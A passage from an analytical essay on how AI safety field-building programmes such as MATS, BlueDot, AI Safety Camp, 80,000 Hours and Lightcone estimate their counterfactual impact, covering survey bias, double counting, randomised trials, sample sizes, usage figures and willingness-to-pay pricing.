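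| Programme | People covered | Time since taking part | In the field | Judged to be there because of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | All 342 admitted | About two years | 123 (36%) | About 20 (6%) |
| AI Safety Camp, looked up | 101 from three camps | Varied | 48 with a publication (48%) | 8 (8%) |
| AI Safety Camp, survey | 24 of about 249 (10%) | Varied | 17, some only with side projects (71%) | 4 (17%) |
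| MATS, survey | 72 (46%) | From under a year to about two years | 78% | No estimate |

Where both numbers are available, the first is four to six times the second. A donor who hears that 80% of a programme's alumni work in AI safety should keep this ratio in mind. It may not apply to MATS, because three months of full-time research with a mentor could change far more careers than a part-time course. But MATS is also much harder to get into, which could have the opposite effect on the ratio.

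### Selective admission

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, and about 120 got an offer, according to an unsigned May 2026 analysis of MATS data. The selectors looked for research and technical skill, and favoured experience close to the work the mentors wanted done. People who get through a process like this have good prospects in AI safety whether or not they attend, so a programme that admitted them would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing.

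Differences in selectivity make it unfair to compare programmes by how many of their alumni are in the field. One commenter on the Arb Research assessment recalled that AI Safety Camp admitted about 80% of applicants in 2018, while MATS admitted about 3% in 2023. The commenter defended the camp's high admission rate, arguing that somebody should serve the large majority of serious applicants whom a very selective programme turns away.

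These evaluations could have followed the rejected applicants as well, but none did. BlueDot made offers to 342 of its 450 applicants, so it could have looked up the other 108 or so. MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list in 2026. If 80% of those admitted and 60% of those on the waiting list were working in the field two years later, and the two groups had been equally promising, MATS would have added 20 researchers for every 100 places.

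Admitted and rejected applicants wouldn't be quite equally promising, since the mentors preferred the people they admitted, but the difference might be small near the cut-off. In three earlier MATS rounds, information from the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated the participants. This suggests that luck has a lot to do with which applicants near the cut-off get in, though the ratings covered only people who were admitted, so we can't infer much about the weakest applicants.

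Rejection can also change what people do. The commenter who recalled the admission rates thought rejection mostly hurt people who were unsure whether they belonged in the field. If some of them give up after being turned down, comparing participants with rejected applicants makes the programme look more useful than it is, because part of the gap comes from the harm of rejection. Even assigning places at random wouldn't remove this problem.

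### Who replies

Four of the 24 respondents to Arb's survey (17%) said that AI Safety Camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. About 225 others didn't answer. If the camp was pivotal for none of them, the rate falls to 1.6%, and each new researcher would cost nearly $190,000 at the larger of the two budgets. That is surely too pessimistic, but the survey can't rule it out, so Arb relied on the careers it had looked up.

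The MATS survey has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 72 replies were a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 78% worked on alignment. The share among all alumni could be as low as 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply worked on alignment, or as high as 90%, if all of them did. MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. According to the unsigned analysis of that survey, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the results should be treated as an upper bound.

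Missing replies can also make a programme look worse. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024. It thought the real number might be up to three times higher, because people take time to report a new job or never report it. Counts of known successes therefore tend to be too low, even though success rates based only on respondents tend to be too high.

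Public profiles are the best way to follow participants who don't answer surveys, because they show where nearly everyone works. The evaluator still has to ask or guess why people work there, since profiles don't include their reasons.

### 80,000 Hours' successive measures

80,000 Hours has been counting career changes for longer than any of these programmes, and has repeatedly changed what it counts. Its first unit was the "significant plan change", a shift of at least 20% in someone's career plans that was plausibly due to the charity. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reports that staff had collected 107 of these by December 2013, including 59 from that year.

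A simple count gives a modest change of plan the same weight as one that transforms what a person can achieve. So 80,000 Hours began sorting the changes into buckets worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. Staff considered how likely it was that the person would have made the change anyway, and how much more good the person would do as a result. A change for the worse could get a negative score. The points were meant to make ten changes rated 10 worth about as much as one rated 100.

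The points allowed for exceptional careers, but the total now depended mainly on a few judgements by the charity's own staff. In 2019 80,000 Hours replaced the points with two measures. One used a fixed test, which people passed if they had taken a different job or course of study and there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so otherwise. In a 2022 survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them passed this test. Staff considered 19 cases the most impressive. The threshold is generous, since among 100 people who only just pass it, about 70 would have made the same change anyway.

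The other measure used detailed case studies to estimate how many years of a person's most productive work 80,000 Hours had added. Compiling it took hundreds of hours, and the results were years out of date by the time they were ready. Different staff gave the same career different scores, and so did the same staff member on different occasions. People may also have been too polite when the charity's own staff interviewed them, and the charity couldn't publish the case studies for others to check. In the end, it weighed its own records alongside outside surveys, including Open Philanthropy's, rather than relying on a single number.

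The tables in the latest review mostly measure activity. In 2024, 80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million, people spent about 579,000 hours with its content, and its advisers held 1,317 calls. The figure of 142 people who used the job board includes volunteer projects and grants, so not all of them are new AI safety staff, and most might have found something similar elsewhere.

The charity made a stronger claim about its headhunting service, which sends lists of candidates to employers. By mid-2025 it had counted 15 cases that year in which someone took a role that "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". The evidence was that the employer hadn't been considering the person and the person hadn't applied. This is good evidence that the employer wouldn't have hired that particular person, but it doesn't show that the job would have stayed empty.

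Tracking users did lead to one clear decision. 80,000 Hours had spent $4.8 million in two and a half years on social media advertising and sponsored YouTube videos. In 2025 its staff concluded from the results that the advertising wasn't attracting its most promising users cheaply enough, so it planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. Comparing two ways of spending money at one organisation is probably more reliable than estimating a cost per career change, because many of the errors affect both options equally.

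### Several programmes, one person

One reader of the Arb Research assessment described getting started in alignment through AI Safety Camp. They had left their job and spent four months learning and working on their camp project while taking an early version of BlueDot's course. They then did two rounds of MATS, and had been an independent researcher for about a year. All three programmes could, with some justification, count this person as a success. A research manager at MATS changed careers in 2025 after doing both BlueDot's courses and the camp. Such cases are common. About a fifth of people who have done one of the field's main fellowships have also done another.

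Programmes can also claim credit for the same organisations. MATS quotes the chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The organisers of AI Safety Camp report that two of their alumni went on to co-found Apollo and four went on to work there. They also list a founder of BlueDot among their alumni, so the camp could claim part of the credit for everyone BlueDot has trained.

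A donor who adds these claims together may count the same people more than once. If three programmes report 20, 15 and 10 added researchers, and the only overlap is five people who appear on all three lists, the reports add up to 45 but cover only 35 people. Adding the claims together can also understate costs. If someone needed the camp, the course and the mentoring to become a researcher, their training cost what all three programmes spent on them, but each programme's cost per researcher includes only its own spending.

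Arb answers that programmes at different stages complement each other. The camp finds people early, and MATS turns those who are nearly ready into researchers. This is a good reason to fund both, since MATS might have weaker applicants if nobody ran anything like the camp. But it also means each programme's results partly depend on the others' budgets, so a donor can't assume that a programme would do as well if the earlier stages closed.

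### Whether a job in the field reduces risk

All these evaluations stop when someone starts working in the field. Arb assumed that more AI safety research is good and didn't try to judge its quality, because it considered that too difficult. If a few researchers do most of the valuable work, counting new researchers can rank programmes wrongly. By that count, a course that adds ten ordinary researchers looks five times as good as one that adds two. But if one of those two produces as much value as twenty ordinary researchers, the first course is only about half as good as the second.

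The value of an added researcher also depends on what the field is short of. One more good candidate is worth a lot when employers can't find any, but when each job has many, a newcomer mostly takes a place that someone nearly as good would have had. Arb similarly argued that producing more researchers won't advance the field if funding is the bottleneck. MATS's partial answer is that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, and founders create jobs instead of competing for them, though some of those start-ups will still compete for the same donors' money.

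"Working in AI safety" covers many different situations, too. The 78% in the first MATS survey included independent researchers, some of whom lived from one short grant to the next. About 1% of respondents worked on making AI more capable, which may increase the risk. One alumnus, who probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, put the chance that this was a change for the better at less than 70%, though it would seem to be the kind of success that these studies try to count.

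BlueDot Impact now advertises that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. The advertisement doesn't define an impactful role or estimate how many graduates would have found one anyway. BlueDot staff acknowledged in their *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that they would ideally measure the good their graduates do, but that measuring it directly is very difficult.

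## Randomised and natural experiments

If a programme picks its participants at random from a pool of applicants, the applicants it rejects are on average just like those it accepts. Their later careers therefore show what the participants would probably have done without the programme, which follow-up studies have to guess. In a natural experiment, an accident such as a storm determines who takes part.

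Very little of this evidence concerns existential risk. No organiser seems to have published a randomised trial of admission to a conference, residency or research fellowship in the field. The closest examples are a tiny trial of reasoning workshops and two trials of career services for people who want to help animals.

### Workshops on reasoning

In 2012 CFAR randomly admitted 15 applicants to its first workshops and kept 17 others as a comparison group. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. CFAR's staff had not expected to learn much. They had asked a few people many questions, mainly to find out which effects to test properly later.

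With groups this small, a trial has a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to above 84% of it. Few workshops raise happiness that much, so the result is weak evidence for or against an effect.

CFAR hoped to run another trial but chose a before-and-after survey instead. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys explained that randomising would have meant finding people who wanted to come to a workshop and then keeping them away for a year. Doing without a comparison group also let him use a larger sample. Of the 196 people who filled in a survey before their workshop, 135 filled in another about a year later. Thirteen of the 24 measures in his summary had improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with about one expected by chance.

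| Measure | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work, study or career | 0.36 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not significant) |

People probably did answer differently after a year, but the workshop may not have been the reason. Keys put less weight on the top two rows because the workshop teaches people what the good answer is. After four days of hearing that they should anticipate obstacles, participants may be more likely to say that they do. Measures that are harder to exaggerate, such as income and a logic puzzle, showed no significant change, though a year is a short time for income to change.

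Keys also checked whether the people who didn't reply could explain the gains. If none of them had changed, the true effects would be 69% as large as he reported, and he thought that too pessimistic. Ordinary ageing can't explain much of the gains either, because conscientiousness rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year among people in their twenties, and his participants gained 0.24.

He had much less evidence against the possibility that people sign up for a workshop when their lives are going badly and then recover anyway. He relied on a poll of CFAR's staff, who thought on average that people arrived when their lives were going slightly better than usual. The poll is thin support, since the whole design depends on people not signing up at a low point. A comparison group drawn from the same applicants would have made that assumption unnecessary. Self-efficacy (confidence in one's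 ability to solve problems) and emotional stability rose in both the 2012 trial and the later survey, which is somewhat better evidence than either result alone.

### Career advice

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find useful work in animal protection, ran two larger trials. One tested a one-hour advice call, like those 80,000 Hours offers, and the other tested a nine-week online course. In each trial, half the applicants got an email apologising that the charity couldn't provide the service.

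| | Advice call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth of it; 42 finished |
| Staff time, including set-up | About 15 weeks | About 10 weeks |

The charity surveyed everyone six months after they applied. The share of people who said they had found a new role in which they could help animals was about ten percentage points higher among those invited to a call than in the control group. People invited to the course reported more changes to their career plans. The charity read this as tentative evidence that both services worked, and guessed that the course was slightly better value because it took much less staff time per person. When Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods, it found effects of about the same size, but none was statistically significant.

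The bigger problem was that people in the control groups were less likely to answer the second survey. Suppose an advice call has no effect, and 30 out of 100 people in each group change jobs. In the invited group, all 30 job-changers and 40 of the others reply, so 43% of the replies report a new job. People in the control group feel less obliged to help, so only 15 job-changers and 35 of the others reply, and 30% of the replies report a new job. The call appears to have raised job changes by 13 percentage points, although it had no effect. A different pattern of missing replies could just as easily hide a real effect.

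The charity avoided this problem by also looking up applicants on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, and it found the results promising. One commenter wanted it to use raters who didn't know which group each person had been in. This would be cheap, and the programmes that already trace their alumni through public profiles could do it too.

After the trials, Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) returned to interviews, asking people who had taken the course and then found a job in the movement how much difference the course had made. It estimated that the total effect so far was equivalent to creating five additional top candidates.

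### The number of people a trial needs

Trials of this kind are usually too small. Suppose 30% of applicants would enter the field anyway and a programme raises this to 40%. By the usual conventions, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of people it needs is roughly:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

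The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Filling in the rates gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 350 people in each group. If everyone had replied, trials of the sizes described above would have had these chances of detecting such a rise:

| People per group | Similar in size to | Chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | CFAR's 2012 trial | 9% |
| 67 | The advice calls | 23% |
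| 160 | The online course | 47% |
| 353 | No trial in this field | 80% |

A rise of ten points would be an excellent result for a cheap course, but a trial the size of the advice-call study would fail to detect it three times out of four. When such a trial does find a significant effect, it probably overestimates the effect's size. With 67 people per group, an observed gap must be at least about 16 points to be significant, so a true effect of ten points would be significant only if the trial overestimated it by at least 60%.

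The required number is also inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If only half the people offered a place take it up, the average rise across everyone offered one falls from ten points to five, and the trial needs nearly 1,400 people in each group.

### When a few people do most of the good

All this assumes that a donor only wants to count people entering the field. If impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for most of it, she would rather measure the good they do, and that takes a far larger trial. Say that 99 out of every 100 entrants do one unit of good each and the hundredth does 100 units. The programme still raises the total by a third, but the amount of good now varies enormously from person to person. The calculation uses those variances, about 30 without the programme and 40 with it, and a difference in average good of only 0.2 units per applicant:

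people per group = 7.84 × (30 + 40) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 14,000

In a trial with 350 people per group, each group would contain about one exceptional person. If one group happened to get a second, it would probably have better results regardless of the programme's effect.

Statisticians often deal with extreme values by taking logarithms or capping them. Keys took logarithms of incomes so that a few high earners wouldn't dominate the average. That makes sense for a study of typical participants, but it discards much of what matters to a donor who hopes to find the next founder of an important research group.

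### A conference that a hurricane cancelled

Researchers who study science in general have got round the shortage of participants by counting papers and pairs of people, which far outnumber careers. In August 2012 the American Political Science Association had to cancel its annual meeting because Hurricane Isaac was approaching, with less than 48 hours' notice according to The Iceberg's summary of the research. People had already decided to go, so researchers can use their plans to identify who would have been there.

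Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, assembled data on 17,467 academics and used a method called difference-in-differences. Co-authorship changes from year to year anyway, so a simple comparison of before and after would mislead. They compared the change among people due to attend the cancelled meeting with the change among people at conferences that went ahead:

effect = (after − before, cancelled meeting) − (after − before, other conferences)

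The cancellation reduced an academic's likelihood of writing an article with another attendee by 16% (18% in a 2017 working version of the study). Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reported, from an early version of the results, that the people due to attend would have been expected to write 624 papers together but wrote 548. Academics who worked far apart on closely related subjects lost the most.

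These are better evidence that conferences create collaborations than positive feedback from any number of attendees. The main uncertainty is whether those collaborations displace others. A political scientist who missed meeting a co-author may have written a paper with a nearby colleague instead, in which case the discipline lost that collaboration but no paper. The replacement paper may still have been worse, because collaborations between attendees of conferences that took place tended to be more successful, especially when the authors were new to each other or worked in different places. De Leon and McQuillin, in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the same cancellation to study 29,142 articles and concluded that conferences also help research get noticed.

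A study by Christian Catalini and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018), found that when travel became cheaper, scientists did more high-quality and novel projects together, and good scientists in weak local environments gained the most. For a conference on AI risk, the clearest lesson is that paying for someone to come from São Paulo may do more than inviting two researchers who share an office building in Berkeley and will meet anyway.

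The 16% figure shouldn't go directly into a model of an AI safety conference. Political science is an old discipline with many other meetings, and its members could meet again the next year. A young field with fewer regular gatherings might lose more from a cancellation, or less if its members talked online instead. Joint papers are a reasonable goal for academics, but a conference on existential risk may aim to change a policy or persuade someone to switch careers.

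### Ninety minutes in the same room

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomised which researchers met. Harvard Medical School was offering $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The team randomly split the 402 participants between 12 breakout rooms, where each spent 45 minutes standing by a poster of their own idea and 45 minutes looking at other people's. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details from all the rooms.

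Among pairs who had shared a room, 0.28% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who had been in different rooms, an increase of 75%. The result was significant at the 5% or the 10% level depending on the statistical model, so it is suggestive but far from certain.

The percentage represents only about eight additional pairs of collaborators. Twelve rooms of 33 or 34 people contain about 6,500 pairs, and the increase was 0.12% of these. The participants spent a total of roughly 600 hours in the rooms, or 75 hours for each additional pair. That time could still have been well spent if one of the pairs did something important, but Boudreau and colleagues didn't measure the value of the collaborations.

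The experiment also does not show that the rooms increased the number of applications. Every application needed at least two investigators, so a radiologist who met a partner in her room might otherwise have applied with someone she already knew. And because everyone attended an event, the experiment compares meeting particular people with not meeting them, and does not show what would have happened without an event.

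The design of these studies is the most useful thing to copy. The organisers of a conference at Lighthaven could randomly assign people to discussion groups, without turning anyone away, and check a year later which pairs had worked together. Even if sharing a group made no difference, they would have learned something about how to run the next conference, at almost no cost. That result would be less informative about a residency. Ninety minutes in a room seems to have had some effect, so a month in the same building might have a much larger one, but none of these studies tested that, and the residents' main product may be their own writing.

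### Writing on a public website

Researchers can randomise what goes on a website, though they can't randomise who has access to LessWrong. Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley (2018), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, had new Wikipedia articles written on scientific topics, published a random half and held back the rest. Later journal papers moved closer in wording to the published articles than to the withheld ones.

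So free public writing can affect what specialists write, as many supporters of LessWrong believe the forum does. Wikipedia is an unusually favourable test, though, because people already look things up there and its articles summarise settled knowledge, while many LessWrong essays argue for contested views. An essay could also change the words people use in a debate without changing anyone's conclusions.

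A forum could run a similar test by commissioning 100 explanations of technical topics, publishing 50 at random and seeing whether researchers pick up their ideas. Other organisations routinely run even smaller tests. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, has randomly shown visitors one of three versions of its pledge page. But tests like these measure the effect of a single article or page, not what would happen if the whole forum closed and its writers moved to their own blogs.

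### Drawing lots among borderline applicants

Selective programmes could fill the gap in the evidence most directly by running a small lottery. A fellowship with 120 places could admit its 90 best applicants as usual and draw lots among the next 60 for the last 30 places. Applicants whom the selectors consider outstanding would still get in, and the fellowship would have to reject 30 of the other 60 even without a lottery. The weak link between MATS applications and mentors' later ratings suggests that selectors are partly guessing near the cut-off.

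Comparing the outcomes of winners and losers would also let a donor estimate the marginal effect of funding, because a larger budget would admit the borderline applicants.

The obvious objection is that the sample would be too small. With 30 winners and 30 losers in each round, the fellowship would need about 12 rounds to reach 350 people per group, or six years at two rounds a year. By then the teaching would have changed. When CFAR's staff described the results of the 2012 trial, they already thought their current workshops were better than the ones tested. Five programmes that pooled their lotteries and measured the same outcome could reach that sample size in little more than a year, plus follow-up time, but they would learn only their average effect.

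Applicants who lose the draw can still join the field's other programmes. If most of them go to a similar fellowship, the trial compares the two fellowships, and a small difference in outcomes doesn't mean that either is useless. That comparison is right for a donor deciding whether to expand one fellowship while the other stays open, but it would badly mislead a funder considering closing both.

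Competition for jobs can bias the result in the other direction. If 50 winners and 50 losers are the only candidates for 20 jobs, each group might get ten jobs without the programme. With it, winners might get 13 and losers seven. The trial would then show a gain of 12 percentage points, even though the programme added no staff to the field. A trial that randomises individuals can't detect this displacement, and one that randomises whole cities or countries would need far more of them than the field has.

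Applicants may also resent a lottery, and some who lose may give up, though hearing that you lost a draw is probably less discouraging than hearing that you weren't good enough. Programmes without a surplus of applicants have a stronger reason to refuse to randomise, since they would have to leave places empty to create a comparison group. CFAR had this problem, but a fellowship that rejects most applicants does not.

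The objection I find hardest to answer is that impact is heavy-tailed. If the selectors are any good, the people who will matter most are among the 90 whom the fellowship admits outright, and the lottery doesn't measure the fellowship's effect on them. A disappointing result would be a good reason not to pay for 30 more places, but a poor reason to stop funding the first 90.

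## Usage figures, replacement costs and willingness to pay

Organisations that run forums, venues and video channels tend to show donors usage figures, such as last month's website visitors, because these can be looked up in a minute, while evaluating a programme by selecting applicants by lottery takes years. Some organisations also convert the usage figures into dollars.

### Visits, ratings and votes

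Google Analytics recorded about 22 million page views on LessWrong in 2025, about 65% more than the year before, and almost twice as many users. Habryka thought the real increase was about half as large, because AI agents now browse the web too. The amount of new content submitted to the site more than tripled, but much of it came from chatbots and broke the site's rules.

Traffic also follows the news. It jumped in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*, and fell back the next year. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka counted about 30,000 "additional" posts since 2017, but he explained in a footnote that he only meant more posts had appeared on LessWrong and wasn't estimating how many would have existed without his team.

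About 600 people attended LessOnline in 2025, and 360 of them filled in a feedback form. On average they gave the event 8.5 out of 10 and the venue 9.1. The organisers could have used low scores to spot problems, but a donor can learn little from high ones, since attendees might rate a good music festival just as highly.

Repeat bookings are better evidence, because they cost the client money. By late 2024, the organizers of every annual conference held at Lighthaven had wanted to return. MATS paid about $1.2 million to book the campus for five months of 2025, but then decided to move to a space of its own.

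In November 2025, Inkhaven's posts received vote scores 80% higher on average than other authors' posts. Of the 212 Inkhaven posts, 11 (5.2%) were among the month's 20 highest-scoring, compared with 9 of the other 536 (1.7%). An Inkhaven post was therefore about three times as likely as any other to reach the top 20, although Habryka put the figure at about twice as likely.

But people who pay to spend a month writing are probably already better writers than average. They also chose which posts to put on LessWrong. Forty-one people writing a post a day produce about 1,230 posts in November, so only about one in six appeared there, and the residents may have kept the weaker ones for their own blogs. It would be fairer to compare the posts with ones the same people put on LessWrong earlier in the year.

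The Inkhaven residency cost Lightcone about $50,000 after fees and sponsorship, mostly because Lightcone couldn't rent the campus to someone else that month. That comes to about $240 for each LessWrong post the residents wrote. If they would have written two-thirds of those posts anyway, each extra post cost about $700 and also took a share of the month that 41 people spent at the residency.

### Pricing attention

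AI 2027 is a website with a detailed story of how AI might develop over the next few years. The AI Futures team and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote it, and Lightcone designed the site. It came out in April 2025 and had about five million visitors and ten million page views that year.

Habryka estimated the value of this traffic in two ways. Advertisers pay about $2 per click from the sort of reader AI 2027 was aimed at, so buying ten million visits would have cost about $20 million. Websites that carry Google's adverts earn about $2 per thousand views, so running adverts on AI 2027 would have earned about $20,000.

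The prices differ by a factor of a thousand because they are for different things. The advertiser pays $2 for one person to stop reading something else and visit his page, while the website earns about $2 for a thousand views of an advert. Perhaps one view in a thousand leads to a click, and if so, the two prices are consistent.

Neither figure measures the value of reading AI 2027. The $20,000 is a kind of minimum, because someone would have paid it. The $20 million is a replacement cost, which measures value only if someone would otherwise have bought the replacement, and nobody was going to spend $20 million on clicks. Similarly, a friend who drives you to the airport saves you $100 if you would otherwise have taken a taxi, but only $5 if you would have taken the bus.

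An advert click also buys a visit rather than a page view, so buying one visit from each of five million people would have cost $10 million. But people who click on adverts are probably less interested than AI 2027's readers, who spent about nine minutes each on the site.

Habryka had already tried several prices on LessWrong's traffic in 2024:

| Method | Assumption | Value of a year of LessWrong |
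|---|---|---|
| Sell advertising space | $2 per thousand views | $40,000 |
| Earn as much per user as Reddit | 3,000 to 30,000 active users | $75,000 to $750,000 |
| Earn as much per user as Facebook | 3,000 to 30,000 active users | $600,000 to $6 million |
| Buy the views as clicks | $2 per click | $40 million |

LessWrong cost over $1 million a year to run, so it looks like poor value for money by the estimate in the first row and very good value by the one in the last. Habryka offered the numbers only as sanity checks, and they are of little use beyond that.

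Replacement cost works much better for one of Lightcone's smaller services, fiscal sponsorship. Lightcone accepts donations and keeps accounts for projects that aren't charities in their own right. Other sponsors usually charge 6% to 12% for this. Lightcone charges nothing and received about $1 million for these projects in 2025, so it saved them roughly $60,000 to $120,000. The estimate is believable because the projects needed a sponsor and would probably have had to pay for one.

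### Comparing AI 2027 with other organisations

Habryka also compared AI 2027 with CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded with about $100 million. He said he would give up everything CSET has published for the attention AI 2027 received. He granted that CSET had done other good, such as helping its first director, Jason Matheny, become head of RAND, a much larger research institute. The comparison shows which Habryka values more, but it supports a dollar value for AI 2027 only if CSET's publications were worth what Open Philanthropy paid.

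Habryka's comparison with 80,000 Hours at least uses a common unit, hours of audience time. People spent about 579,000 hours with the charity's content in 2024, and by late 2025 they had spent 745,000 hours on AI 2027. He put the charity's budget at $15 million a year and reasoned that anyone who considers the charity worth funding should have been willing to pay at least that much for AI 2027.

But 80,000 Hours spent only $10.4 million in the year when it recorded those hours, or about $18 an hour. At that price, the time people spent on AI 2027 is worth $13 million. The $10.4 million also paid for advice calls, a job board and headhunting. If those provide half of the charity's value, the figure for AI 2027 falls to under $7 million. Habryka gives Lightcone about 30% of the credit and the AI Futures team gives it nearer 15%, so Lightcone's share is worth between $1 million and $4 million.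 Habryka's version of the calculation justified Lightcone's whole budget two or three times over.

AI 2027 cost about $750,000 to make, or $1 for each hour that people spent on it, compared with $18 per hour for 80,000 Hours. But Habryka chose AI 2027 for the comparison after it had become a hit, whereas the $18 is an average over everything 80,000 Hours made, including work that hardly anyone read. A donor who spends $750,000 on a similar project can't count on it being as successful.

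### Minutes per dollar on YouTube

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, made the same sort of comparison for about ten video channels. They wanted a standard unit for AI safety work, like those that charity evaluators use in global health, and started with videos because the data were easiest to get. Their unit was the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

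adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

- **Qa** is the importance of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1. Viewers of Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, got 4, and those of Robert Miles, one of the first people to make videos about AI safety, got 12.
- **Qf** is how well the video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Miles. Every other channel got less than 0.5.
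- **Qm** is how far the evaluator agrees with the message, from −1 to 1.

They divided the adjusted minutes by each channel's costs, minus its advertising and sponsorship revenue. The costs included unpaid work, valued at the rate the creator would normally charge. Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A dollar spent promoting an existing video on YouTube buys about 8 minutes of viewing, and a dollar would pay someone on the world's average income to watch for 10 minutes. These benchmarks aren't adjusted for quality, which makes the channels look better in comparison. But the adjustment explains only a small part of the gap, because one of the better channels, the interview show Cognitive Revolution, had a combined weight of only about 2.4.

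The creators soon disputed the data. Abramovitch and Chen had credited Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips on TikTok, with 18 adjusted minutes per dollar. Trazzi replied that they had missed most of his viewing time and tripled his costs, and that the correct figure was 389. Abramovitch defended the higher costs because they included weeks that Trazzi had worked unpaid. With Trazzi's viewing time and Abramovitch's costs, the figure is about 120. Trazzi later argued that his clips deserved a combined weight of 1 instead of 0.1, which would raise his figure to almost 3,900. The highest estimate for the same clips is more than 200 times the lowest.

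Miles calculated that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. The study put his costs at $1 million, but he had received about $300,000 in grants. It also left out another channel, Computerphile, which accounted for most of the time people spent watching him. Chen explained that the $1 million was also meant to cover years of unpaid work.

Better records would settle most of this, but not the question of what to count. One commenter, Jeff Kaufman, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million people watch for an hour, although the second adds up to more minutes. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but would prefer the hour if five or six million people watched it. When another commenter, Michael Dickens, ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217, against 36 for the runner-up.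 Short clips had not been among the best on the original measure. The creator Drew Spartz argued for longer videos, pointing out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short one, presumably because viewers seldom act on it.

An evaluator could instead count the actions that a video prompts. In May 2025 a little-known channel called Siliconversations made a video urging people to email their representatives about AI. The video led to over 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Rational Animations made a video with ControlAI, the campaign group that provides the emailing tool, and it got 1.4 million views. Trazzi, who had talked to people at both organisations, believed that this second video led to far fewer emails. If so, ranking the two videos by minutes watched or by views would put them in the wrong order for a donor who wants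 emails. A donor who wants more people to become researchers would learn little from emails or views, because changing careers can take years.

Another option is to measure changes of opinion. The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles in newspapers and magazines, surveyed people who had read them. On average, 22% were lastingly persuaded that AI is an existential risk. The Observatory estimated that it had persuaded about 1.8 million people in all, but its founder thought the readership figures it used, mostly based on circulation, might be too high. People taking a survey may also read an article more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine.

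All these totals depend heavily on the audience weights. Abramovitch suggested that an audience consisting only of the US president might deserve a weight of 1,000,000,000. If every other reader has a weight of 1, one minute of the president's time is worth 22 times as much as all 745,000 hours that people spent on AI 2027. The vice president has read AI 2027, so with weights anywhere near this large, its value depends on what he and a few others did as a result, and the other five million readers add very little.

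Abramovitch and Chen acknowledged that their figures are averages, whereas donors need to know what the next dollar would achieve, and they didn't think the results should cause large shifts in funding. Some of the averages are based on very little data. AI in Context, the channel run by 80,000 Hours, had made only one substantial video, for about $126,000. It did very well, and Chana Messinger, who works on the channel, expected later videos to be less successful.

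### What Lighthaven's clients would pay

Organisations that rent Lighthaven could spend the money on something else, so the most they would pay is better evidence of its value than a rating. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* reports that Lightcone asked many of the hosts it already knew at what price they would be indifferent between Lighthaven and their next-best option. Lightcone then estimated how much each event would add to its own costs and charged the price halfway between the two amounts.

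Suppose a conference would cost Lightcone an extra $40,000 and its organisers would pay up to $80,000. The price is $60,000, and each side is $20,000 better off. If C is the extra cost and W is the most the host would pay:

price = (C + W) ÷ 2

On average, hosts put W at about twice C, so the price is (C + 2C) ÷ 2 = 1.5C. The value to the host is 2C, or 1.33 times the price. Event revenue in 2025 was about $3.1 million, which implies a total value of about $4.1 million, compared with running costs of $3.6 million. Habryka concluded that Lighthaven is worth funding for anyone who thinks the organisations that use it are worth funding.

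The pricing rule keeps this ratio at or above 1 and below 2. If W is k times C, value divided by price is 2k ÷ (k + 1), which equals 1 when a host would only just cover the cost and 1.5 when k is 3. Lighthaven needed a ratio of 1.16 to justify its costs in 2025, so fairly small errors matter.

Hosts probably understate the maximum they would pay, which would make the 1.33 too low, because every dollar they take off that figure saves them 50 cents. If the organisers in the example would really pay $100,000 but say $80,000, they save $10,000, and the true ratio is 1.67. Many hosts also raised their estimates after their events.

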